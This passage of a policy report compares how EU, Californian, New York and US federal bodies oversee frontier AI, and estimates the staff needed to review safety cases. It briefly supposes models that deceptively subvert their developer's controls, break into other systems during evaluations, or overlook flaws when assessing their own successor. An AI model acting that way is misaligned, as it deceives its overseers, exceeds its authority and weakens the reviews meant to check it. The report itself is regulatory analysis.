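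The bigger difference is that the office doesn't have to read the report, let alone accept its argument, before people start using the model. In this respect the EU's regime is more like the British regime for chemical plants than the one for oil platforms. The developer has to supply the report by the time the model goes on the market, and in some circumstances may send an interim version and finish the report up to 15 business days later.

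The code sets a better standard for the evidence. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that evaluators should have suitable access to the model, including versions with few safeguards where necessary, and recommends giving them at least 20 business days before release. Developers must normally engage independent evaluators too, unless the new model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one, which is partly the developer's own judgement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that an open letter to EU leaders complains that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify their claims. The Commission is at least building secure environments in which to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

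### Who receives what in California and New York

Under California's SB 53, large developers publish their safety frameworks on their own websites. The Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires, receives two things from developers:

- Incident reports, within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident. If people are in imminent danger, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.
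- Summaries of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, normally every three months.

The summaries give California information about models that the public can't use, where the EU's reach is uncertain. The incident rules are less helpful. Kodama and Chen summarise the reportable incidents as deaths or injuries from loss of control or stolen weights, catastrophic risks that materialise, and models that deceptively subvert their developer's controls. Deceptive behaviour in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. A developer might therefore not have to report a model that quietly breaks into another company's systems during an evaluation and injures nobody, though a court could read the law more broadly.

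California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework, but no one is required to judge whether the framework is good enough. Illinois has the same gap, and California won't have an auditor's report from Illinois to use until 2028.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will pay for a new office in the Department of Financial Services and send it disclosure statements and incident reports, the latter within 72 hours in most cases. The office will oversee compliance and publish a yearly report from 2028. The attorney general can sue to enforce the act and has set up a unit to lead that work, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The unit will also deal with chatbots, digital scams and data privacy, all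 of which will probably produce far more complaints than frontier models do.

New York requires developers to describe their safety measures "in detail", whereas California requires them to describe only their approach. More detail makes a broken promise easier to prove. The version of New York's bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Enforcing that ban would have required someone to judge how safe the model was. The governor and the legislature removed the ban in their negotiations, which also removed the need for that judgment.

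### The American federal institute

CAISI still tests models only with developers' agreement, but in 2026 it changed its name, its leaders and, in practice, the people it answers to. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president told the government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

A CAISI director hired in April lost the job within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of CAISI's parent agency took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House (CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). By November CAISI still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. The White House had also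 asked CAISI officials to report there informally (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*).

Critics fear that the White House could tone down findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being close to the president could bring CAISSI more attention and money. Both could well happen. CAISSI still has a role in the government's voluntary testing of models before release, which the president ordered in June. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts that order with the lighter approach of September, when the president praised companies' "self-policing". Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, writes that several bills in Congress would require audits or tests before release, but none has become law.

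### The functions side by side

In the table, "required" means that a law or the body's official instructions tell it to perform the function, and "permitted" means that the body may choose to perform it. Each of the two state columns covers both the receiving office and the attorney general.

| Function | EU AI Office | California | New York | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance check | Required | Permitted | Required | Absent |
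| Adequacy check | Permitted | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Guidance | Required | Absent | Permitted | Required, but not binding on developers |
| Coordination | Required | Permitted | Permitted | Required |
| Testing | Permitted | Absent | Absent | Required, if developers agree |
| Research | Required, on test methods | Absent | Absent | Required, on test methods |
| Inspection | Permitted, through documents, interviews and model access | Permitted, in a legal investigation | Permitted, in a legal investigation | Absent |
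| Enforcement | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Absent |
| Promoting AI | Required | Absent | Absent | Required |

The adequacy check passes the purpose test most clearly, yet no body in the table has a general duty to perform it. The AI Office comes closest, because it can evaluate any model the rules cover and must assess the alternatives to the code that companies like Meta offer. Legislators may have avoided creating a general duty because they doubted that anyone could do the work yet. It is also much harder to agree on what companies should commit to than to agree that they should keep their commitments.

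By contrast, the EU office and the American institute are both charged with promoting AI, although the conflict test suggests giving that job to another body. The European Commission says that the AI Office promotes an "innovative ecosystem of trustworthy AI" as well as enforcing the rules. Separate teams do these jobs, which reduces the conflict between them, but the teams share a budget and a commissioner.

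### How many people the reviews would take

In June a committee of the US House of Representatives approved a bill that would write CAISI into law and give it $20 million a year. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called this insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal and conceded that nobody could yet know the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Counting the reviews a regulator would have to do gives at least a rough idea of the staff it would need.

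The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months for one round. The rest of this estimate for the EU is guesswork:

- Ten developers have models that need a full review. (The EU's law starts at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and also covers Chinese developers.)
- Each makes three major releases a year.
- Each release needs two rounds, one to find the gaps and another to check the developer's answers.
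- Every round takes four person-months, though the second may be quicker.
- A reviewer has ten working months a year after holidays and training.
- Every two reviewers need one colleague for legal work, security or management.

The reviews then take 10 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 240 person-months a year. That requires 24 full-time reviewers, or 36 people including support staff.

The AI Office's safety unit, A3, has 37 staff according to tportal and 38 according to Soares. Besides reviews, the unit handles incidents, information requests and the code of practice. If these other tasks take half its time, about 18 people are left for reviews, half as many as the estimate requires.

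The result changes a lot with the assumptions. Each row of the table changes only one.

| Change | Person-months a year | Staff needed for reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 36 |
| Five developers instead of ten | 120 | 18 |
| Six major releases each instead of three | 480 | 72 |
| One round instead of two | 120 | 18 |
| Reviewers repeat important tests, at four person-months per release | 360 | 54 |
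| AI tools do most of the reading | 144 | 22 |
| Full review of one release in three, and a one-month check of the others | 100 | 15 |

Changing several assumptions at once widens the range further. The regulator would need 144 people for reviews if there were 15 developers with four releases each, three rounds and repeated tests, while five people could be enough for five developers if it used sampling and AI tools. Outside estimates are near the top of this range, although they cover more than safety reviews. Pour Demain, a think tank, wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph, and Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* says the work will probably take more than 150.

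#### Help from AI tools

The row for AI tools assumes that reading, sorting and cross-checking documents takes up half of each round, and that tools cut this half by four-fifths. A round then takes 2.4 person-months instead of four. The other half, which includes interviewing engineers, designing checks and deciding how much an unresolved doubt matters, takes as long as before.

Developers have the same AI tools, and if these help them go from three major releases a year to five, the regulator's workload returns to 240 person-months. The best tools also come from the companies under review. A model that assesses the safety case for its own successor might miss the same flaws as the model that helped write it, or might even have an incentive to overlook them. Using tools from several developers would reduce this risk, but someone would still have to check a sample of the results by hand.

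#### Reviewing a sample

Sampling saves the most staff of any option in the table, but it misses more serious flaws. Suppose a full review catches a serious flaw 80% of the time and a one-month check catches it 20% of the time. If the regulator fully reviews one release in three, chosen at random, and gives the rest the one-month check, its chance of catching a serious flaw falls from 80% to 40%. It saves more than half the staff but misses three times as many serious flaws.

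A regulator can do better by choosing the releases that look most dangerous for full review, as Britain's nuclear inspectors do with the parts of a safety case. It also needs to choose a few at random, because developers will learn which features attract a full review. Sampling is probably unsuitable for a model whose weights a company wants to publish.

### Budgets and pay

Britain's AI Security Institute has by far the most staff for this kind of work. It has an annual budget of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, many of whom took a pay cut to join, according to Mint. A quarter of its technical staff could fill the 24 reviewer positions in the estimate, but no British developer has to send it a safety case.

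ABC News reports that CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. If each person costs $250,000 a year, including office and equipment, the 36 people in the estimate would cost $9 million, leaving $1 million for running tests.

Pay limits differ as well:

| Body | Pay | Other limits on hiring |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Above usual civil service rates, up to about £145,000 in 2025 advertisements | Accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs |
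| EU AI Office | $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025 advertisements, with low tax | EU citizens only, pressure to balance 27 nationalities, and months of waiting |
| CAISSI | Ordinary federal pay stops a little below $200,000 | The House bill would cap the number of "critical technical experts" |

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* is the source for the EU's pay range and both European bodies' hiring rules, as they stood in 2025. Technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year. No public body will match that for everyone, but Britain's experience suggests it doesn't have to. The British institute has attracted people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind for a fraction of that pay by offering purpose, access to unreleased models and freedom from ordinary civil service procedure. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025.

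### Whether a narrower remit would solve the shortage

The AI Office has well over 100 responsibilities, according to Transformer, and only 38 of its 145 staff work in the safety team. A recent change to the law also put it in charge of AI products that a developer builds on its own model and of AI inside very large online platforms. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and campaign group, said such limited resources should go to the few developers with the most capable models.

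A narrower remit would help less than these figures suggest. Relieving a copyright lawyer of work on training data summaries wouldn't qualify them to judge a biology test, and the office could hire a biologist instead only once the lawyer's post became free. Even the safety unit may not have the right mix of skills for the work. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, quotes Virkkunen as saying that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

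If half of the unit's non-review work moved elsewhere, about 28 people would be available for reviews, eight fewer than needed. Moving all of it would free enough people in theory, but reviewers need the incident reports and the answers to information requests to know which claims to doubt.

A narrow remit can also leave out important work. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services very little to do, and no one there checks safety frameworks. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in Dagens PS, raises a different concern. She wants the Commission to resist putting all its enforcement staff on hacking and loss of control just because those risks make headlines. That is a good reason to keep staff working on the AI Act's other risks, but they need not be the people who review frontier models.

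### Whether a larger budget would

More money would help CAISI, which can barely afford the reviewers in the estimate, let alone tests. Paying each of the 24 reviewers $1 million a year, and keeping the 12 support staff's pay the same, would cost $27 million a year. That is more than the House bill offers but well within the $100 million that Obernolte proposed, and it is small compared with the billions that governments worry a disaster could cost.

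But federal pay rules would prevent CAISSI from paying those salaries, and the proposed cap might prevent it from hiring that many experts. Its first director of 2026 stayed only a few days, and more money wouldn't have changed that. Nor would it restart publication if the obstacle is political. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain similarly argues in tportal's report that the EU's Commission needs competitive pay, secure contracts and direct lines of communication as well as a larger budget.

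The AI Office's record supports him. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty in September 2025. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office has since filled the adviser post. An unfilled post draws no salary, so a bigger budget would have done little to fill either vacancy unless it also raised the salary on offer.

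The Commission wants 38 more people to enforce the new rules. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes them as additional staff who will begin monitoring companies, but Soares reports that the posts still depend on the EU's 2027 budget. If all 38 went to safety reviews, the office would have about 56 people for work that the main estimate says needs 36, so in theory funding the posts would solve the staff shortage.

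The office has grown more slowly than it planned. In September 2025 it had just over 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of the year, but by the following July it had added only about 20, for a total of 145. At that rate, filling the 38 posts would take more than a year and a half, and the ten developers in the estimate would make about 48 major releases in that time.
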